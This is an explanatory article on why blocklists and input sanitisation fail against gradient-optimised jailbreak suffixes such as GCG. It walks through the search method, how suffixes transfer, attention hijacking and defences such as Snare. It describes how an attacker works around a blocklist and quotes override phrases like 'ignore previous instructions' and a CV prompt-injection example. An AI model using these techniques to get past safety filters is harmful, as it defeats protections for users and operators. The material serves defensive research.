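# Why input sanitisation and keyword filtering fail against gradient-optimised perturbations

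## What do input sanitisation and keyword filtering assume?

Input sanitisation and keyword filtering are ways of protecting a computer system from hostile input. Input sanitisation removes, escapes or normalises parts of an input before the system acts on it. A keyword filter, or blocklist, rejects any input containing listed words, strings or patterns. Web developers and email providers relied on both for years before chatbots existed, and companies that run large language models (LLMs, the neural networks behind chatbots) have since adopted them.

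Input sanitisation and keyword filtering both assume that a dangerous input will look like one somebody has seen before. A gradient-optimised perturbation need not, because an attacker computes it from the target model by searching for whatever change to the input will produce a chosen output.

### The path of a prompt

A prompt sent to a deployed chat system usually passes through four stages. First, an input filter checks the text and may block it. A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each one with a number, because neural networks compute on numbers. Next, the model takes the sequence of tokens and produces an answer, one token at a time. The model is also a safeguard, because its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests. Finally, an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it.

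Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* describes this arrangement for a commercial service, with classifiers running on both the prompt and the completion. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole path as

$$\mathsf{Filter}(\mathsf{LLM}(\mathsf{Filter}(P)))$$

where P is the prompt. The inner filter either passes P along unchanged or replaces it with a fixed response, and the outer filter does the same to the answer. An attacker therefore has to get past the input filter, the refusal training and the output filter with a single prompt. Most earlier studies attacked the model alone, and Xin and colleagues argue that their success rates may overstate what an attacker would achieve against a complete system.

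### Lists, patterns and normalisation

The simplest filter looks for an exact match. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the documentation for Amazon's filtering product, suggests using one to block competitors' names, for example, so that a shop's chatbot never discusses a rival shop.

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings, so nobody has to list each one. For example, `\d{4}-\d{4}` matches any four digits followed by a hyphen and four more digits, such as the order number 4821-0937. Operators of Microsoft's blocklists mark each entry as either an exact match or a regular expression.

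Normalisation converts variants of a text into one standard form before the comparison. Stream, a vendor of moderation software, gives the example of a blocklist containing "dogs". The filter catches "Dogs, are great" because it ignores capital letters and adjacent punctuation. It does not match parts of words, so a longer word containing "dogs" would pass. Each normalisation step lets the filter catch more variants, but only those a developer anticipated.

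Keyword filtering is still recommended today. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a recommended national standard for generative AI services from China's State Administration for Market Regulation, took effect on 1 November 2025. According to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, it specifies a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries.

### What attackers want, and how to score a defence

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker plants text in data the model will read, hoping to make the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model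 to approve it.

The programmer Willison (2024) complained that people constantly confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt, a test quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. The categories can still overlap. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also recognises "direct" prompt injection, in which the user supplies the overriding instructions, and users can jailbreak a model this way.

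A request for something dangerous usually has to name the dangerous thing somehow, which gives a keyword filter's blocklist something to match, but an instruction like "Approve this candidate" contains no dangerous word.

Two numbers describe how well a defence works. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted. Researchers often use another model, called the "judge", to decide whether an attempt succeeded. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a filter wrongly flags. Neither number is enough on its own, since a filter that blocks every input stops all attacks but also blocks all harmless inputs.

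*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) shows the tradeoff between blocking harmful prompts and answering safe ones. When an input filter was placed in front of a small language model, the share of 720 harmful prompts it answered fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, but refusals of 250 safe prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. A tiered version, which also reviews the output for selected prompts, refused only 4.0% of the safe prompts but let the model answer 5.6% of the harmful ones. The safe prompts were designed to sound alarming, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. The harmful prompts were plain requests without jailbreaks, so 2.4% is a poor guide to how often the model would answer prompts designed to evade the filter.

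What an attacker can do depends partly on their access to the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries. Grey-box attacks fall in between, as when an attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, consider white-box resistance only an aspiration for LLMs. Companies can keep their parameters secret, and an attacker who has an open model's parameters could simply train it to stop refusing.

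An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must pass. NIST treats this as part of the white-box setting, but an attacker may know the filter well and the rest of the system badly. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) assumes an attacker who has the filter's source code and thresholds but cannot see the records a particular installation has built up. This is a realistic assumption for any open-source filter.

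### Why a database can keep data apart from commands

The standard example of successful input sanitisation is the defence against SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and the attack works on programs that build a query by joining a user's text to their own. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* describes a program that looks up an account balance by customer name. If a user types a quotation mark followed by some SQL into the name field, the database treats the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the rest as part of the command.

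SQL has a published grammar that specifies exactly which characters end a piece of text and begin a command. A developer can therefore write a routine that "escapes" those characters, marking each one so that the database treats it as ordinary text. The list of characters is short, and the developer can get it from the manual instead of from past attacks.

Even so, OWASP strongly discourages relying on escaping, because the rules vary between database products and it cannot guarantee that escaping will stop every injection. It prefers prepared statements. The developer defines the query first, with a blank for the name, and supplies the name separately, after the database has fixed what the command is. If the name contains SQL, the database treats it as text that matches no customer, and nothing has to recognise it as an attack. The protection comes less from cleaning the input than from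 keeping it out of the command. David C says SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites.

An LLM has no such blank to fill. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of any web page the system has fetched all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Inside the model, as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". NIST traces many weaknesses of LLM applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in a passage that Willison reposted, contrasts LLMs with the telephone system, where such a separation was possible. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train a model to prioritise instructions from certain sources, but David C regards these measures as overlays on a technology that does not make the distinction itself. He advises limiting what the system can do when an injection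 succeeds. A defender who still wants to keep hostile text out has to recognise it.

### Viruses and spam

Antivirus signatures and spam filters rely on recognition, and their record is less encouraging. A classic antivirus signature is a sequence of bytes taken from a known malicious file, and it catches exact copies very well. Malware writers responded with programs that re-encrypt themselves for each new victim, which changes the bytes but not the behaviour, so vendors have to keep issuing new signatures.

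Spam filters went through something similar with words. When filters learned that "Viagra" was a sign of spam, spammers wrote "vi@gra". Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied a subtler response in 2005. A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind at the time, gives each message a score:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_i \log\frac{P(\text{word}_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(\text{word}_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

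The opening term reflects how common spam is overall. Each word adds to the score if it is more frequent in spam and subtracts from it if it is more frequent in legitimate mail. The filter blocks any message whose score exceeds a threshold. Because the score is a sum, a spammer can keep every word that raises it and add words typical of legitimate mail until the total falls below the threshold.

Lowd and Meek tried this on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with the threshold set to give a false positive rate of 10%. They counted how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through:

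| What the spammer can do | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Guess, with no access to the filter | 112 words | 149 words |
| Send about 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| Send more than 60,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter on ordinary mail. But it was easier to defeat for anyone who could send test messages, because it put heavy weight on a few words. Accuracy on ordinary mail was therefore a poor predictor of accuracy against spammers who adapt.

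The only remedy Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. The attacks had cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and almost 100%, and retraining on examples of them restored it to roughly its old level. But they tested the retrained filters on the same kind of attack the filters had just learned from. In live use, retraining works only if the defender does it faster than spammers find new words, which Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)".

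### Three premises

These cases show what a defender takes for granted when relying on a filter of known patterns:

- Dangerous inputs share a visible surface, meaning words, characters or patterns that harmless inputs mostly lack.
- Those surfaces are few, or they change slowly enough for the list to keep up.
- The filter and the system behind it read the input in the same way.

These assumptions nearly hold for a database. An input can't break out of a text field without characters that the grammar reserves, and the grammar seldom changes. The weakest assumption is that the filter and the database interpret the input the same way, since an escaping routine written for one database product may be wrong for another. Prepared statements avoid this problem because they don't use a filter. Spam also has visible features that a filter can match, but they change, so the filter has to be updated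 to keep working.

Each premise is doubtful for a neural network. Munirathinam tested the regular expressions of prompt-shield, his own open-source filter, on 8,276 attack prompts from three public collections not used in its design. They caught about 92% of the injections that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but 35% to 45% of subtler injections, which contained no such telltale words. Attacks therefore share wording that a filter can match when the attackers happen to use the expected phrases.

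There is also little reason to expect attacks to take only a few surface forms. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because there are endless ways to reword an attack. Spammers at least had to discover which words worked, which took time or thousands of test messages. How long a blocklist helps protect a model depends on how fast an attacker can produce working strings that are not yet on it.

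Keyword filtering assumes that the filter and the model read an input the same way. The filter compares characters, but the model computes on tokens, and a token's effect on the output depends on everything the model learned in training. NIST describes a related gap inside the model, "mismatched generalization", where an input falls within what the model can understand but outside what its safety training covered, such as text in a less common language. A blocklist of English words covers even less than that training, since it has no entry for the same request in any other language the model knows.

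A language model also processes text that means nothing to a human reader. A database rejects a query outside its grammar with an error, but a language model computes an output for any sequence of tokens.

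## What is a gradient-optimised perturbation?

The target model's gradient guides the search for a gradient-optimised perturbation. Researchers first ran such searches against classifiers of images and computer files, where the mathematics is simpler than for text.

### Images

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. A classifier turns that list into a probability for each possible label, such as "panda" or "ostrich". The loss, written L, is a number that measures how wrong the answer is. It is low when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability, and high when it doesn't.

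The gradient of the loss is a list of how fast the loss changes as each number it depends on changes. To train a network, developers compute how the loss depends on the network's parameters, shift each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. An attacker with white-box access can do almost the same calculation, but holds the parameters fixed and computes how the loss depends on the pixels. The result shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to make the classifier more wrong.

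Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount ε. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label computes the loss for that label instead, and subtracts the step to reduce the loss.

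A linear classifier shows how changes too small to notice can alter a model's answer. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.5 or −0.5 and adds up the products to get a score. The attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 to the score, so together they add 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. If the classifier converts scores into probabilities with a logistic function, raising the score from −2 to 3 raises the probability from 12% to 95%.

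Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, because about half would raise the score and half would lower it. The total change would typically be only about 0.16. The gradient shows which way to change each input so that all the changes push the score in the same direction. This combined effect grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still changes by only 0.01. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

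Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The step was a quarter of the full brightness range, which is easy to see, though people can still read the digits. Photographs need a much smaller step. A step of 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, a deep network, gave to a picture of a panda. This step size is about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

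They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because these networks behave too much like linear classifiers. That explanation is doubtful, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks respond less linearly along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. The example above shows how small changes can add up, but this may not fully explain why they work on deep networks. An attacker with a useful gradient can exploit the vulnerability without knowing its cause.

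Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with the first experimental observation of the phenomenon. Their method took many steps instead of one to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. On handwritten digits, these changes cut a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

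Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to evade software that detects malicious PDF files (*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, 2017, work dating from 2013). The detectors counted certain keywords in a file's internal structure. Deleting a keyword could break the file, so the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear detector. Neural networks were harder to evade at first, because in many places their gradient was close to zero and gave the search no direction. They became easier to evade once the search also favoured files that resembled harmless ones.

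Keyword counts are whole numbers, so an attacker can't add a hundredth of a keyword. Biggio and colleagues suggested that the attacker instead choose the possible change that best matches the direction of the gradient. Attacks on text work in much the same way.

### Choosing among tokens

The number that stands for a token is only a label, so token 500 is no more like token 501 than like any other, and there is no token 500.01. The model uses this number to look up the token's embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of continuous values that represents the token inside the network. An attacker can compute the gradient with respect to an embedding, but moving the embedding a little way along the gradient usually leads to a point that matches no token, so the attacker can't type it into a chat window.

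The gradient can still help an attacker choose between real tokens. If one token replaces another, the loss changes by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})\cdot\nabla_{e} L$$

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the two tokens and the gradient is the one at the old token. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results.

For example, suppose embeddings have only two entries, the current token is at (1, 0), and the gradient there is (2, −1). Replacing the token with one at (0, 1) is a move of (−1, 1), so the loss should change by (−1 × 2) + (1 × −1) = −3. Replacing it with one at (2, 0) should raise the loss by 2. An attacker who wants a lower loss would shortlist the token at (0, 1).

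These are only estimates, because the formula assumes that the loss changes along a straight line from one token to the other. That assumption is good for a tiny change to a pixel but less reliable for replacing a token, which is a jump. A swap with a promising estimate may do nothing or make the attack worse, so the attacker has to run the model on the shortlisted swaps to see which ones work.

### From HotFlip to GCG

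*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) applied this kind of estimate to classifiers that read text letter by letter. In one example, changing a single letter in the word "mood" moved a news story from the "World" category to "Sci/Tech". HotFlip finds such a letter by running the classifier forward once to compute the loss and backward once to compute the gradient, which it uses to estimate the effect of every possible change. Testing the changes directly would take a separate run for each one. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy at sorting the stories was 87.5% before and 85.7% after.

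Each HotFlip attack was made for one text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for short strings that would work on any text. The researchers averaged the gradient over a batch of examples, so that a token ranked highly only if it seemed to help across the batch. Adding three words to positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The researchers had excluded opinion words such as "amazing" and "awful" from the search because they would have made the attack too easy.

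The same search also has harmless uses. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) suspected that badly worded questions were hiding some of what language models know, so in *AutoPrompt* they used gradients to find better prompts. The language model RoBERTa judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly 85% of the time with a handwritten prompt and 91% of the time with one found by the search. That prompt was a string of unrelated words that a person would be unlikely to write. AutoPrompt used the gradient only to shortlist tokens, then ran the model with each one and kept the prompt that scored best.

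Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended this line of work to chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that the search can change.

A chatbot has no "correct label" to attack, so the loss needs a different definition. GCG uses the probability that the model will begin its answer by agreeing to the request:

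$$L = -\log p(\text{agreeing opening} \mid \text{request} + \text{suffix})$$

The loss is low when the model is likely to begin its response with the target words, which agree to the request. The model generates each token based on the ones before it, so once it has begun by agreeing, it will often go on to answer, and the search doesn't need to specify the rest of the response.

From there GCG repeats a short loop:

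1. Rank. Use the gradient to estimate, for every position in the suffix, which replacement tokens would lower the loss most.
2. Test. Pick some of these replacements at random and run the model on each one to measure the real loss.
3. Keep. Adopt the replacement with the lowest measured loss, and start again from the new suffix.

"Greedy" refers to the last step, which takes the best immediate option without planning ahead. A "coordinate" is one position in the suffix. AutoPrompt chose a position first and compared replacements only there, whereas GCG compares replacements across all positions. Zou and colleagues found that this change made the search far more successful for the same number of tests.

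The loss doesn't reward a suffix for making sense, so the results usually look like gibberish. The change is still called a "perturbation", although it doesn't have to be small as it does with images. Jain and colleagues point out that nobody inspects most chatbot inputs by eye, so an attacker gains little by making the change invisible.

### What the search costs

In the set-up that Jain and colleagues used for testing defences, the suffix had 20 tokens and the search ran for 500 steps against two models at once. They put the cost at 513,000 model evaluations. This fits 512 candidates per step plus one calculation of the gradient, repeated 500 times on each of the two models:

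$$500 \times (512 + 1) \times 2 = 513{,}000$$

An attack on an image classifier may need only one to five gradient calculations. Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on images, and finding a single string can take hours even on several GPUs.

The search would take much more computation without the gradient. The models in that test have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 ways to replace one token in a 20-token suffix. Trying them all for a single step would take more evaluations than the whole 500-step search does with the gradient. Testing every possible suffix would take about 10⁹⁰ evaluations.

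Jain and colleagues argue that for language models it makes more sense to limit how much computation an imagined attacker can use than to limit the size of the change, as researchers do with images. On that view, a defence that makes the search for a suffix take much more computation is worth having even if it can be beaten in principle. But once a suffix exists, anybody can paste it into a prompt without repeating the search, so the computation per use depends on how many requests and models the suffix works on.

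### Reusing a suffix

Researchers call a suffix universal if it works on many different requests. To find one, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 requests and searched for a single suffix that would lower the total. The resulting suffix worked on most of 100 new requests, on both open models they attacked this way.

Even a suffix built for one request often works on some others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes 1,200 suffixes, each optimised on a small open model for a single request, and scores each by its success rate over 741 harmful requests. Most worked on at least 2% of the requests, which is a low threshold, and success rates varied widely between suffixes.

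Wallace and colleagues recognised in 2019 that universality would matter for security because one skilled person can find the string and people who know nothing about gradients can then use it. However, a defender can add a widely shared string to a blocklist.

A suffix transfers if it works on a model other than the one the attacker optimised it on. An attacker without access to a model's parameters can't compute its gradients, but can use an open model's gradients to optimise a suffix and hope that it transfers.

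The earliest experiments showed that adversarial inputs made for one model can also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for one classifier and tested them on others, which misclassified between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair. Biggio and colleagues labelled only 100 PDF files by querying the target detector, then used them to train an imitation of it. Attacks computed on the imitation evaded the real detector nearly as often as attacks computed on the detector itself.

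Early results on chatbots were mixed. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on small open models and tried them on commercial ones. They succeeded on 86.6% of requests with GPT-3.5 but only 2.1% with Claude 2, counting a request as answered if any of several suffixes worked. This may be because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled GPT-3.5 more closely. Longer searches didn't always help. After a certain point, the suffixes kept improving on the open models but got worse on the commercial ones, which suggests the search was fitting quirks of the open models.

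In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied how suffixes that transfer differ from those that don't. They generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. Much of their analysis concerns transfer between requests within the same model.

It relies on an earlier discovery about how models refuse. As a model processes a prompt, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is known as the refusal direction, v. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. Ball and colleagues measured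 how far a suffix moves the activations, a, away from refusal:

$$\text{push} = a_{\text{request}}\cdot v - a_{\text{request}+\text{suffix}}\cdot v$$

Within each of the four models, suffixes that pushed the activations further away from the refusal direction were more likely to work on new requests. The size of this push was the strongest predictor of success on three of the models. On Vicuna, the strongest predictor was how closely the request lined up with the refusal direction before the suffix was added. These two measures, along with how far the suffix moved the activations in other directions, explained 19% to 69% of the variation in success, depending on the model.

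Similarity in meaning between requests mattered much less, explaining at most 5% of the variation in how well a suffix built for one request worked on another. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others.

These are mostly correlations. When Ball and colleagues reworded requests to change how they aligned with the refusal direction, success rates changed as predicted, but only weakly, with correlations of −0.08 and −0.18 on the two models tested. Suffixes also transferred better from Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, to Qwen 2.5 than from Qwen to Llama. There were too few successful transfers from Qwen to Llama to identify what predicted them.

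All four of those models are small by current standards. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested transfer to larger ones, using prompt injections aimed at AI agents that can send emails or make payments. Strings optimised with GCG on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. This is more encouraging for companies that keep their parameters secret than the 2023 results were, but it covers only one gradient method on one kind of task. A search that needed only the target's replies did better than GCG on every model they tried. Poor transfer also does not protect open models, because anyone can compute their gradients directly.

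## Why does no list of known patterns cover optimised strings?

A blocklist cannot cover optimised strings because there are too many possible strings to list. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible suffixes of 20 tokens. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number above 10¹⁰⁰ for models such as Llama 3, whose vocabulary exceeds 100,000 tokens.

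A list entry that bans one token rules out every suffix containing it. But even if a defender banned half of the 32,000 tokens, 16,000²⁰, or about 10⁸⁴, 20-token suffixes would remain, and ordinary users would lose half of the vocabulary too.

Nearly all of these strings are useless to an attacker. Nobody has counted the ones that work, but even if only one in 10⁶⁰ did, there would be 10³⁰ of them. They don't seem to be scarce in practice. Zico Kolter, who helped introduce GCG, told the New York Times that you can create "as many of these attacks as you want" in a short time (Metz, 2023).

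Kolter's team disclosed the attack to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before publishing it. According to WIRED, each company blocked the published attacks, but Kolter sent the magazine new strings that worked on ChatGPT. Blocking the published strings was still worthwhile, because people could no longer copy one from the paper and had to run their own search or find somebody willing to share a new string.

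A list of suspicious phrases does no better than a list of old suffixes. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) gives "ignore previous instructions" and "jailbreak" as typical entries. People write such phrases for their meaning, but GCG's loss measures only how likely the model is to begin its reply by agreeing. The chance that a random 20-token string contains a given three-token phrase is less than one in a trillion. GCG doesn't choose tokens purely at random, but it favours the wording of an old attack only if that wording lowers the loss.

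### A ban is one more constraint

An attacker who knows what is on a blocklist can build it into the search. GCG ranks possible replacement tokens at every step, so the attacker deletes the banned ones from the ranking and uses the best of the rest. In mathematical terms, the problem changes from "find the string s with the lowest loss" to

$$\min_s L(s)\quad\text{subject to } s \text{ containing no listed pattern}$$

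A toy spam filter shows what happens next. Suppose it gives each word a fixed score, adds up the scores, and flags any message with a total of 2 or more. "Claim" scores +1.5 and "prize" scores +2.5, so a message with both words scores 4.0. The spammer wants to keep both words and looks for others to add:

| Words on the blocklist | Words the spammer adds | Total score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
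| None | None | 4.0 | Yes |
| None | "zorp" twice, at −1.9 each | 0.2 | No |
| "zorp" | "regards" twice, at −1.2 each | 1.6 | No |
| "zorp", "regards" | "agenda" three times, at −0.7 each | 1.9 | No |

A word can affect the total without having a meaning. "Zorp" is an invented word, but it could have acquired a negative score because it appeared by chance in a few legitimate messages the developer used for training.

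After each ban, the spammer switches to the next-best word. The bans help somewhat, because the remaining words are weaker and the spammer needs more of them. But a filter that blocks "regards" will also block a lot of ordinary mail.

The toy filter has a limited number of words with negative scores, so a defender could eventually ban them all. A language model has no such list because a token's effect depends on the tokens around it, and a token that helps in one suffix may do nothing in another. These tokens also come from the same vocabulary as ordinary prompts.

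Wallace and colleagues applied this kind of ban to their own search for triggers by excluding opinion words, and they still found words that made the classifier misjudge most positive reviews.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) gives a related theoretical result. Assuming certain cryptographic puzzles exist, it proves that for some specially built models, no filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. Because these models are contrived, the result doesn't rule out good filters for the models people actually use.

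### Why gibberish affects a model

It is less obvious why meaningless text should change a language model's answer. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif investigated this in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, but only for GCG suffixes and mostly on one small open model, Gemma 2 2B.

Chat software wraps each user message in a template of marker tokens before passing it to the model. These tokens show where the user's turn starts and ends, and where the answer should begin. In a suffix attack, the model therefore processes the request, then the suffix, then the closing template tokens, before starting its answer.

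Information can pass from one token to a later one only through attention, which computes how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, the researchers cut the attention links from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Cutting the links to the closing template tokens made almost every attack fail, while cutting the others rarely did.

The suffix must do more than get the model to open with a word like "Sure" and continue from there. When the researchers wrote an agreeing opening into the answer themselves, cutting the same links still made most of the attacks fail.

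They then tried the reverse. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same request and copied the attention output at the closing template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though their text hadn't changed.

The researchers also measured how much of the attention output at the last template token came from the suffix. They call this the suffix's dominance:

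$$D_{\text{suffix}}=\frac{Y_{\text{suffix}}\cdot Y}{Y\cdot Y}$$

Here Y is the total attention output in one layer, written as a list of numbers, and Y_suffix is the suffix's part of it. For example, suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), for a total of (4, 0). The suffix's dominance is then 12/16 = 0.75, and the request's is 4/16 = 0.25. The dominance scores of all the parts of a prompt add up to 1.

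GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other suffixes tested, which included random text, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers the suffix accounted for nearly all of the attention output and the request for almost none. The request remains in the prompt, but it has little influence when the model begins its answer.

This fits Ball and colleagues' finding that suffixes push activations away from the refusal direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar shift in a version of Llama 3 8B trained to refuse along several directions at once. Jailbreak prompts weakened five of those directions by 10% to 58%.

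Dominance also helps explain why some suffixes work on many requests. Across 350 suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.55 between a suffix's dominance in one of the later layers and the share of requests it worked on. Other things must matter too.

Successful suffixes are alike largely in their effects inside the model, which a text filter does not examine. Two suffixes can have the same effect on attention without sharing a word. GCG suffixes do usually share one visible trait, being very improbable as text, but a blocklist only matches listed patterns and cannot measure how improbable a string is.

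A defender who controls the model can modify its internals directly. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the closing template tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their strength. On a set of 1,500 attack prompts, this cut the success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. The suffixes were optimised without this defence in place, so an attacker who optimised against the modified model might do better.

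Another option is to look for signs of harmful content inside the model. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that attacks suppress some of the model's attention heads, while others still respond to harmful content. A detector can use the heads that still respond.

### Filtering the request instead of the suffix

A suffix attack consists of a harmful request and an optimised suffix, and GCG's search changes only the suffix. The request often stays in plain words, so a filter can ignore the suffix and look for the request.

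The toy spammer got through by adding words because the filter used a total to decide what to block. If the filter had blocked every message containing "prize", adding zorps would not have helped. Likewise, a blocklist entry that matches a dangerous request will still match it when 20 tokens of gibberish follow.

This protection works only if the attacker doesn't reword the request. Rewording requires no gradient, and a filter that depends on particular words can miss the new version. Models' own refusals can also depend on particular words. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that replacing the one word most associated with refusal made small open models refuse fewer harmful prompts, although their answers became only slightly more harmful.

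The other problem is that harmless questions contain the same words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations in which people defending computer systems in an authorised competition asked models for help. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of prompts with equivalent meaning that avoided them. The models could at least use the rest of the prompt as context, whereas a blocklist containing "exploit" would have stopped every prompt with that word.

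*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters used to clean training data, describes similar drawbacks. It cites earlier research showing that word blocklists suppress material from sex educators and harmless mentions of body parts and identity terms. In the audit's own experiments, the filters also missed some unsafe text. Three guard models, which are classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe, were run on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, and they labelled between 1.5% and 4.2% of them unsafe.

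More than two thirds of the sentences flagged by one guard model, Llama Guard, were about privacy or intellectual property, though some of those verdicts may be wrong. None of the filters was designed to detect these categories. For example, a sentence can reveal somebody's home address without containing any word that belongs on a blocklist.

More sophisticated filters reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Xin and colleagues found that even filters built on large models sometimes flag harmless text because its wording resembles harmful content, most often in the category of physical harm. Filtering requests is therefore most useful when harmless questions rarely contain the listed words.

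### Changing the model so that a list can work

A defender can try to influence what an attacker finds instead of listing everything the attacker might find. Shan, Wenger and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019). They trained artificial weaknesses, called trapdoors, into a network so that a gradient search for a wrong label would tend to find those first. A detector then flagged any image that activated the network in the same way as a trapdoor.

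The trapdoors caught several standard attacks with high accuracy. But the security researcher Nicholas Carlini then helped design two attacks that avoided them, and both effectively broke the basic version of the defence.

Snare applies a similar idea to adversarial suffixes. Du and colleagues first choose 100 "trap tokens" that are rare in ordinary text. For example, some tokenisers use different tokens for "String" with and without a space in front, and the version without the space is much rarer in natural language.

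They then make training examples by joining a harmful request to a random suffix, and create a copy of each in which a trap token replaces one token of the suffix. Training adjusts the model towards four goals:

1. The copy should have a lower loss, from the attacker's point of view, than the original. This makes trap tokens look like progress.
2. The gradient should rank a trap token above all other replacements, so that a search is likely to try it.
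3. The copy's loss should nevertheless stay above a fixed floor, so that the model remains unlikely to give the harmful answer.
4. After a suffix with a trap token, a harmless reply that isn't a refusal should be more likely than the harmful answer. Some attacks stop searching once the model stops refusing, and these will stop with nothing useful.

Another term in the training preserves the model's answers to ordinary requests. The whole modification is an add-on with at most about 0.1% as many parameters as the model.

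The intended result is that a search either gets stuck or produces a suffix containing trap tokens. To trace an attack, the defender calculates

$$\Phi=\frac{\text{number of trap tokens in the prompt}}{\text{number of tokens in the prompt}}$$

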